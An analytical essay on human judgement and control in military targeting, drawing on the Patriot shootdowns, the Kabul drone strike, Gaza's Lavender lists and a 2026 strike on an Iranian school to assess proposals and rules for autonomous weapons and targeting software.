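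The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the first shootdown. The battery's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery's crew. Their identification equipment got no reply from the Tornado, probably because the Tornado's own equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide. They lacked the wider picture of air traffic that other units had, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

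The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the British inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. Iraq's air force did not fly during the war, which made an air-launched missile very unlikely. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. The inquiry concluded that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft once it changed course.

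More time would therefore have helped even if the crew had done nothing with it. In the second shootdown, the crew may not have known that they were deciding to fire. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the military analyst Paul Scharre, the unit had its launchers on standby when its screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready.

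The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined these failures in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that the operating procedures were largely automatic, as they would need to be under heavy missile attack, and it called for more involvement by operators. It also pointed to the scale of the air war. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over an area with 60 Patriot units, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If software misclassifies only one friendly aircraft in every 100,000 observations, a million observations still produce

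1,000,000 / 100,000 = 10

false alarms. An operator who knows that the system is right 99.999 per cent of the time has every reason to trust it in general. But in a war where the enemy's aircraft stay on the ground, an alarm about an attack from the air is probably false.

The crews needed to know which of the system's classifications were reliable in that particular war. Simply distrusting their equipment would have been a mistake. Patriot batteries also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, which the board counted as a substantial success, and a crew that hesitates over a real missile may die.

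### Eight hours of video in Kabul

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and according to intelligence reports the next attack might involve a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city.

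The people who ordered this strike had time and live video. Drones followed Ahmadi for about eight hours as he ran errands and gave colleagues lifts. The people watching mistook the containers of water he loaded into the car for explosives. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike. In November 2021 he blamed it on mistakes in carrying out the operation, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication, and said he had found no violation of the law. The video shows a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer could easily have missed the child.

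An invented calculation shows how hours of watching can make a weak suspicion look strong. Suppose that a team starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that a driver is an attacker, so the odds are 1 to 99. Each hour they see something ambiguous, such as a stop at a building or a heavy container. If an aid worker would do these things just as often as an attacker, the odds should not move. But if the team treats each observation as twice as likely to come from an attacker, then after eight hours the odds are

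(1/99) × 2⁸ ≈ 2.6,

which is a probability of about 72 per cent. Each misreading is small, and a supervisor who questioned any one of them would have been told, with some justice, that the case rested on all the others.

The whole team misread the situation. Its members had received the same warning and were following the same car, so they could not easily correct one another. More hours of video would probably have made them more certain they were right. Information from other sources, such as the fact that one of Ahmadi's stops was an aid organisation's office, could have changed their minds. Said recommended bringing in people whose job would be to challenge the team's interpretation.

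The Kabul strike also weakens the hopeful view that remote operators judge better because they can watch for a long time in safety. The people in the strike cell were in no danger themselves, but they believed that many others would die if they let the car go.

### Target lists in Gaza

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel bombed Gaza at a rate that depended on a large supply of targets. The journalist Yuval Abraham described one source of these targets in *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. He interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved with the systems that supplied targets.

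By their account, Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. A second system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike, and a third, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a suspected militant entered his family home. Staff checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's names and found about 90 per cent correct. After that check, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining why it had marked each person.

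One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human". Officers used the time mainly to confirm that the target was male, since the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks. At that pace, one person could get through the whole list in

37,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 206 hours,

or about 26 eight-hour shifts. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 mistakes. Suppose that a quarter of these were women, which is an invented share. The check would then remove 925 mistakes and leave 2,775, and about 7.7 per cent of the remaining names would still be wrong. The officers said that the mistakes included police officers and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who had a militant's name or his old phone. A glance at someone's sex cannot detect any of these.

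They also said that in the first weeks the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, a limit that applied to whole classes of target. *The New York Times* reported separately, in December 2024, that an order issued on 7 October had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. If this is accurate, senior officers had already set the acceptable number of civilian deaths per target, which Hill and Brandt disagreed about, for thousands of people whom nobody had yet identified, and the officer at the screen had only to decide whether the target was a man.

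The Israeli military disputes the central claims. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definitions, and that commanders assess proportionality for every strike. It also rejected any suggestion that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

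Part of the dispute is about words, because both descriptions could fit a database that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. *The Guardian* found a February 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence colonel explained how his unit had used machine learning to find Hamas commanders by searching for people similar to known members. He stressed that people made the decisions. The talk supports Abraham's account of the technology but does not show how carefully anyone reviewed the names after October. No public official investigation has settled that question. The officers' accounts agree in detail, but six people cannot represent a whole army, and practice may have varied between units and over time.

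If the 20-second reviews happened as the officers described, they meet none of the standards for judgement in the argument for a human decision. Nobody could have considered in 20 seconds whether a man's role was to fight, or who else was in his house. More time would have helped only if the reviewers had also received the underlying material and the army had wanted them to use it.

### The school in Minab

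On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the total at 182.

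The school building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Builders fenced it off between 2013 and 2016 and opened three public entrances, and the school painted its walls blue and pink (Just Security, *When Intelligence Fails*). The school also had a website and had been online for years (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). The database that American forces used for targeting still listed the building as a military facility.

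The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but has not publicly accepted responsibility. In October, its leaders planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is known about the decisions behind the strike therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

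The most recent official findings come from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported on 17 September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, notes that the mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray. The attackers had aimed at this building, but the mission did not say they knew it was a school. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and went ahead recklessly.

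Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime is in dispute. According to a March analysis in Just Security, the main international standard requires intent and knowledge, and an error from an old database falls well short. The analysis added that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for their subordinates' mistakes unless someone had specifically warned them. Later reporting described more general warnings. Sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed alerts that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency", as Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A warning that a file is old does not identify the building as a school, but it is a reason to check again.

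In 2019 an American analyst noted changes to the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Targeting officials relied on seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, according to a *New York Times* report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures exist for analysts to report doubts about a target and for anyone to review it afterwards.

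The UN mission said that the United States had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry does not mention this intelligence. Both accounts could be true, since a report about a commander might have raised the priority of an old target. The Pentagon's report may settle this if it is published in full.

### Software and review in Minab

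American forces planned the campaign using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven helped identify priority targets and choose weapons for them. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had entered the school site, still under its old classification, into Maven along with other potential targets, and that the site emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

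No published evidence shows that software classified the building as military or decided to attack it, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in the same article that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Early on, sources quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed human analysts and thought AI unlikely to make this kind of mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

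The later accounts give software a more important role but do not contradict this. People made the wrong entry and failed to correct it. Maven then cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information, though Bloomberg's sources could not explain why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

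If staff assumed the entry was sound because Maven showed no warning, they made the same kind of omission error as the pilots and students in the experiments. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeats CNN's finding that the target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Officials who dismissed these alerts were not deferring to a machine. Different people may have made the two mistakes in different systems. The alert may also have appeared on so many Iranian targets that it no longer distinguished any of them.

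Several layers of human review failed to catch the entry. Targets normally pass analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders before a crew launches anything. If five reviewers each had an independent, even chance of noticing a wrong entry, all five would miss it only

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent

of the time. If four of them only read what the first had written, the chance of missing it would remain 50 per cent. Just Security makes the same point about the lawyers, whose review would not have exposed the error if it started from the stale classification. An estimate of civilian casualties would have had the same flaw, because a planner who thinks that a building is a barracks does not expect to find children in it.

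A review by the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm might have been more independent. The Pentagon built up these teams after the Kabul strike, and their work included mapping where civilians were (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Before the war, Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the school site. Officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether a review would have led to a warning.

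Checking the targets need not have taken long. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Spending ten minutes on a recent satellite image of each would have taken about 167 hours, or roughly two working days for ten people. Ten minutes is an assumption, and many targets would need far longer, but a playground and a football pitch are not hard to see. The army had also had about a decade to look. Minab therefore differs from the *Vincennes*, where the decision had to be made within minutes. The target in Minab was a fixed building that would still have been there the following week, and the deadline came from the campaign plan.

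Nobody seems to have had a chance to reconsider once the attack began. Just Security's March account describes three missiles. It reports that the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first and that the second hit that room. Bloomberg's later report mentions only two. Neither establishes whether anyone on the American side assessed the first strike before the second landed.

The army has also been slow to learn from the strike. Cohen's sources said Central Command had restricted access to what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still launching attacks could have used it. A US official defended the handling of the case, saying the failures went back years and needed more examination.

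### Attacks that someone stopped

All five cases are failures, so they can show how human review fails but not how often. Suppose operators review 1,000 proposed attacks, of which 50 are unlawful, and stop 45 of the unlawful ones. The public hears about the other five. It would also hear about five if only five of the proposals had been unlawful and the operators had stopped none.

Cases of restraint sometimes become known, usually by accident. In July 2006 an American drone photographed about 190 people in rows at a funeral in Afghanistan. US officers believed they were Taliban fighters, but the rules of engagement forbade attacks on cemeteries, and the Americans did not fire. NBC News published the photograph that September, and much of the reaction came from people who thought the army had missed an opportunity. Arkin later tested his ethical governor on a similar scene, and it also held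 fire. A machine can obey a rule about cemeteries, so this case is weak evidence for the special value of human judgement.

Carlson's decision aboard the *Sides* is better evidence, because he correctly interpreted an aircraft's behaviour when no rule settled the matter. People outside the navy know about his decision only because another captain misjudged the aircraft.

Failures can also stay hidden. The Pentagon defended the Kabul strike for more than two weeks, and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous". The military admitted the mistake a week after *The New York Times* published an investigation that identified Ahmadi. If the strike had hit a town that reporters could not reach, the records might still describe it as the killing of a bomber.

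Machines now stop some attacks too, and these are no easier to count. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies that human reviewers might have missed, but gave no number.

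## When a human must judge, and what the rules require

American staff could have rechecked the file on the Minab school at any time in the decade before the attack, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had only the last few minutes to make a check that could have saved the airliner. The argument for a human decision does not establish when the human must make it. Asaro wants a human determination in every case, and Heyns wrote in a later essay, which Heller quotes, that a human being should "decide afresh" each time. Heller replies that when an autonomous weapon kills, a human has already decided.

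Two hypothetical cases help to test these positions. In the first, a frigate commander sees four enemy missile boats on radar, in open sea with no other vessel near them. The commander releases a weapon that will search the water around them for ten minutes and attack any vessel of their type. In the second, a commander sends a weapon to circle above a town for two days and attack any truck that carries a rocket launcher. Nobody will approve the individual attacks in either case.

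### Deciding before the weapon is released

Heller thinks autonomous weapons only carry out targeting rules that people have given them, so it is a mistake to object that the weapons decide to kill. On this view, people make that decision when they choose which kinds of person and object a weapon will attack, and the weapon is still their tool even if they don't foresee everything it does.

This is a good answer to the question of who is responsible, but a weaker answer to the demand for judgement, because a person can decide to kill without reasoning about it. Unlike the frigate commander, who decided to attack four particular boats on the screen, the commander over the town decided to attack whatever fitted a description.

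A description can be enough if it settles most of what has to be judged. An enemy warship is a military objective by its nature. Once the commander knows that the vessels are missile boats and that no civilians are near, little remains to judge except whether a crew tries to surrender during the ten minutes. A truck with a rocket launcher is a military objective too, but the commander cannot weigh the harm to bystanders without knowing which street the truck will be in and when. Asaro's demand is fairly easy to meet at sea. Over the town, the commander could meet it only by counting two days of attacks as a single case, and the demand would then require very little.

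Roorda (2015), in *NATO's targeting process*, places human judgement in the planning of an attack. On this view, the law of war requires the people who order an attack to make sure that its effects are lawful, and the weapon itself need not tell civilians from fighters or assess proportionality. NATO staff work through six phases, in which they analyse the commander's goals, develop and validate targets, compare weapons, assign them, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the results.

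The process leads up to what Roorda calls the central decision, after which no human can influence the direct violent effects. A sniper makes this decision by pulling the trigger. With a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, the decision comes some time after launch. With a machine that finds and attacks tanks by itself, it comes when the commander sends the machine out, perhaps long before the machine finds a tank.

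Whoever makes the central decision needs to know at least five things: the present situation, how the weapon will behave, how the situation may change before the weapon takes effect, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the mission's orders require. The frigate commander can probably know all five, but the commander over the town cannot know how the situation will change in two days.

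A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a civilian vessel the weapon could mistake for a missile boat enters the search area once every 50 hours on average, and that a truck it could mistake for a rocket launcher appears in the town once every 4 hours. If the arrivals are independent and the average gap between them is *g* hours, the chance of at least one arrival in *t* hours is

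1 − e^(−*t*/*g*).

| Place | Ten minutes | Two days |
|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.3% | 62% |
| Town | 4% | Over 99.9% |

This risk is much lower in ten minutes over the town than in two days at sea. The weapon may correctly classify a vessel or truck that arrives during that time and not attack it. But the commander's judgement did not cover the new arrival, so only the machine determines whether it is attacked.

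The same figures show why Roorda's remedies can work. Planners can shorten the mission, shrink the area, cordon it off, give a warning, or restrict the weapon to targets that look nothing like the civilian objects nearby. A commander who still lacks confidence that the effects will be lawful must postpone or cancel the attack. By that standard, nobody could launch the two-day mission as it stands. Roorda also notes that although a more sophisticated weapon can handle harder missions, commanders may restrict it more tightly because they do not understand how it will react.

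But Roorda's account of NATO practice raises a difficulty for the argument. When staff have approved only a type of target, such as enemy vehicles of a certain model, and one turns up unexpectedly, they must collect more information about it and get approval before they attack. A weapon that attacks every launcher it finds skips this step. Roorda could reply that the commander gave approval at launch, but the step exists because nobody had the necessary information then.

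The argument also assumes that people do the planning. Roorda thought a weapon would be truly autonomous only if machines did everything from setting goals to choosing when and where to launch. In 2015 he called that idea disturbing but unrealistic. People still set the goals, but Maven helped American staff pick priority targets in Iran and match weapons to them, which is the work of NATO's second and third targeting phases. The argument therefore places human judgement in planning, the stage where armies now use the most decision support.

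### Three proposals for control

Campaigners and many governments call for *meaningful human control*, which means that people have enough information, time and power over an attack for the decision to be theirs. The campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the Protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, introduced the phrase to the debate. States have never agreed on a definition, and the main proposals would treat the two invented weapons differently.

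| Proposal | Ten minutes at sea | Two days over a town |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed levels of control | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Control that varies with the mission | A human approves each attack, unless the limits on area and time are very tight | A human chooses each target |
| Certification in advance | Allowed if the weapon outperforms people at sea | Allowed only if the weapon outperforms people in towns |

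Sharkey applies the same five-level scale to every weapon. At the first and most demanding level, operators must know the target area at the time of the attack, notice any changes since the attack was planned, deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and have a quick way to stop the attack. At the second level, the operator chooses from a list of targets drawn up by a program. Sharkey accepts this if the operator has time to consider whether any of the listed targets is permissible, but warns that people are tempted to choose the top target when the list is ranked.

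He rejects the other three levels. An operator who only has to approve a single target is prone to automation bias. An operator who has only a short time to veto an attack has even less opportunity to question it, and the attack goes ahead if nobody acts, which undermines the law's presumption in favour of civilians. At the fifth level, nobody is involved once the weapon is active.

The first level protects the operator's reasoning about whether an attack is justified, because it requires deliberation and supplies the means for it. The lower levels mostly just keep a person present. But the scale sorts arrangements by who picks the target, which is an imperfect guide to how well the operator reasons. An operator given one name, three hours and a drone to check it can judge the case properly, while an operator given ten names and two minutes cannot. Sharkey's conditions about time and awareness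 are therefore more useful than the level numbers.

A flat ban on the lower levels would also rule out weapons that are fairly easy to justify. The frigate commander, for example, had reasoned about those four boats. Defences that shoot down incoming rockets are an even clearer case, since a rocket has no right to life and a human needs about half a second to see a threat and react.

Several definitions of meaningful human control share Sharkey's requirement that someone be able to stop the attack. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, compares four of them and finds that three include a power to intervene. DiNapoli considers this too narrow and inconsistent with what states do. The power to intervene is valuable when circumstances may change, as they will over the town. But it does not show that anyone had a good reason to attack, and a sniper can have a good reason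 to fire despite being unable to stop the bullet afterwards.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single standard for all weapons. By default, they would require a human to select each target, either directly or from a program's suggestions. States could then agree on rules that allow less human control in exceptional cases, depending on the mission, the setting and the weapon's abilities. For example, supervision with a veto might be enough for a purely defensive system that fires only at objects. At sea or in a desert without civilians, a weapon could select targets with people on board, but a human would have to approve each attack and check whether anyone was surrendering. They would allow full autonomy only within limits of space and time so tight that a human had really chosen the target, which might be true of the frigate commander's weapon.

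This scheme fits the argument for a human decision better than fixed levels do, because it requires the most control where the most judgement is still needed. At sea, the main question that planning cannot settle is whether the enemy is surrendering, and the required approval addresses that question. But the scheme cannot ensure that the person who approves an attack thinks about it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would also require systems to explain their recommendations and armies to train their operators, but experiments suggest that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Their exceptions also depend on states agreeing about particular weapons and uses, which could take a long time.

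### Certification instead of control

M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues against relying on control at the moment of attack in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). In 1994, American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. Cummings concludes that people under time pressure with too much imperfect information are very far from having meaningful control, and that they have the most meaningful control when they decide beforehand what to attack and under what conditions.

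Cummings would rely instead on certification, which Heller also favours. In the first of its two layers, a senior decision maker approves the target and sets the conditions for attacking it. In the second, engineers and the military must prove that the weapon would do better than humans in similar circumstances. Cummings thinks armies would be obliged to use a weapon that could meet that standard for moving and unexpected targets. Cummings also wants to end the American policy that protects weapons manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents.

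In 2019 Cummings thought that only weapons for fixed, well-mapped targets met the standard, and illustrated the problem with a program that could not recognise a school bus lying on its side. Computer vision has improved since, so the example is dated, but it is still hard to predict what mistakes a system will make in unfamiliar conditions.

A certificate is also only as good as the match between the tests and the war. Suppose that soldiers misidentify 4 per cent of targets everywhere, while a weapon misidentifies 1 per cent in open country and 10 per cent in towns. If nine tenths of the trials take place in open country, the weapon's overall error rate is

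0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

The machine would pass as twice as good as a soldier and then do two and a half times worse over the town. The condition about "similar circumstances" would prevent this if certifiers test each setting separately and commanders use the machine only in settings where it passed.

Heller adds that control at the moment of attack will become harder as weapons improve. An operator who watches a screen for hours must either stay alert throughout, which is exhausting, or switch suddenly from idleness to intense concentration, which causes mistakes. Nobody could follow every choice made by a large swarm of weapons that share information and coordinate their strikes.

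These are serious problems, but people can also judge badly in the calm before a battle, on which Heller relies. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Faulty maps caused the error, and a review failed to catch it. Planners usually have days or weeks to prepare attacks on fixed targets like this one. Cummings treats the Tomahawk missile, the type that struck the school in Minab, as a model of a weapon that meets the standard. The UN mission found that the attackers had aimed at the school building, so a more accurate missile would not have helped.

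Only the first layer of certification therefore protects reasoning about justification, and only if whoever certifies the target examines it using up-to-date evidence. The second layer concerns the weapon's reliability. Over the town, where no one can examine the individual targets beforehand, certification would replace the question of whether each attack is justified with whether the weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. That could satisfy someone who holds the capability version of the argument, but it would do almost nothing to address Asaro's concern.

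### American policy

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and replaced by a new version in January 2023. It requires reviewers to check that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allows "appropriate levels of human judgment". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected.

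The word "judgment" suits the argument for a human decision better than "control", since someone can have complete control of a weapon and use it without thinking. American officials have repeatedly rejected proposals for meaningful human control, and DiNapoli suggests that they sometimes read "control" too narrowly, as manual control. But the Pentagon's standard requires only that a weapon *allow* people to exercise judgement, so a weapon can meet it even if its operator never deliberates. The Pentagon could also decide that judgement at launch was "appropriate" for both of the invented weapons.

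The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, concerned that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but no report of an updated directive had appeared by early December, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force.

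The Pentagon had already revised its doctrine on targeting in April. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, so this account relies on a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine's new chapter on the future says that AI will initiate actions while a human monitors, and that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

The difference between initiating and monitoring matters most when there are more cases than anyone can examine. Suppose a system proposes 100 attacks during a shift and the operator has time to study 40. If each attack needs approval, the other 60 have to wait. If each goes ahead unless the operator stops it, the other 60 take place without anyone having studied them. The operator may work equally hard and reason equally well in both arrangements.

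Under the doctrine, forces must also avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. The doctrine states that automation does not replace human thinking and that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. It also anticipates using AI to compare data from several sources and check whether they agree. Such a check might have exposed the old entry for the Minab school if one of the sources had been current.

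A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. What this assurance means depends on what counts as the loop. DiNapoli gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic. The driver is in the loop if the loop includes steering and switching the system on, but is only on the loop, supervising, if the loop consists of managing the speed. Similarly, if a commander approved a campaign and software initiated every attack in it, an official could truthfully say that a human was in the loop.

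These passages describe a possible future and do not authorise a particular weapon, but the direction is clear enough. In September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

### The talks in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 5 September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work on the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Their report describes what such weapons are, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. It does not settle whether the instrument should be binding.

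Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, welcomed these points but called the report significantly watered down. Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version omits references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law.

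The cuts are awkward for anyone who wants people to judge in advance. In Roorda's account the commander has to know how the weapon will behave, and in Cummings's the certifiers have to show that it is reliable. A text that calls for human judgement but leaves out predictability and reliability omits much of what a person would need to judge. Removing ethical considerations leaves the legal tests in place but drops the question of whether anyone should carry out a given lawful attack.

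In November the convention's parties met in Geneva to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. But the parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

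Countries at UN talks agreed on 21 November to spend two years developing an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts will recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that the path to binding rules was "still open", according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

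The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, and the ICRC thinks this unpredictability endangers civilians. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) cites a warning from the UN human rights office that weapons which target people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. Many supporters of binding rules want them in place before the weapons become too common to regulate.

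The United States and Russia opposed binding rules and have long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. That law does apply to every attack with an autonomous weapon. Roorda likewise thought that meaningful human control added nothing to existing law and sound procedure. Military competition is another reason to oppose binding rules, since a state that kept to a treaty might face an enemy that did not. Compliance would also be hard to verify. For example, inspecting a Patriot launcher would not show whether its crew used the automatic mode in battle.

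The difficulty of verifying compliance is an obstacle to new rules, though it also affects any voluntary promise to keep a human in charge. The argument that existing law is enough is less convincing. Existing law requires a commander to judge an attack, but states disagree about whether a commander may judge two days of attacks at once, and new rules could settle that. They could limit how long and over what area a weapon may search, and specify which targets it may attack without further approval. A binding agreement without the largest military powers would still not cover many of these weapons.

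### Software that only advises

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the software in the proposed strike. The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and engage targets, and software that recommends a man as a target to an operator does not engage anyone. Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap because it explicitly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons.

DiNapoli illustrates this gap with three systems that the US Army tested in 2020. TITAN gathered and combined data from many sources, Prometheus used the data to recognise threats and produce coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched the targets with weapons. Together they covered most of the work between detecting a target and firing at it, but the directive didn't apply to them because none was a weapon. According to DiNapoli, no public rules specifically cover a Pentagon system that nominates targets, as Israel's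 Gospel does, unless it is part of a weapon.

Legal reviews of new weapons leave much the same gap. Article 36 of the Protocol requires its parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. It does not accept a duty to review new means and methods in general, so many targeting programs never receive such a review. A review of targeting software would have to establish that the software's recommendations leave the human's judgement intact. A state that argued no review was needed because a human judges each recommendation would be assuming this.

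Extending the rules to advice from software is also difficult. Some military writers think AI should never nominate targets, while others reply that nomination is not inherently unlawful or unethical. A rule covering every program used in targeting would also cover maps and spreadsheets. A more workable rule would apply to software that names targets, ranks them or recommends attacks, and would require testing it together with the people who use it, under their normal time limits.

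DiNapoli would apply meaningful human control to AI throughout the targeting process, and proposes that control is generally meaningful if a human can "understand and shape" a system's outcomes. This approach would cover decision-support systems, and it drops the requirement that someone be able to interrupt every attack. An operator who knew only a name and a score would not understand the outcome, and one who could only approve or refuse would have little chance to shape it. But the definition requires only that a human can understand and shape outcomes, so it would need to be combined with some check that operators do so.

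The law of war already applies to the proposed strike, so the commander must do everything feasible to verify the target, regardless of what software the army uses. But the American directive would cover only the weapon. Reviewers might confirm that the bomb strikes only what an operator selects, without asking how long the operator had to select it or whether the screen showed any evidence other than what the system had selected.
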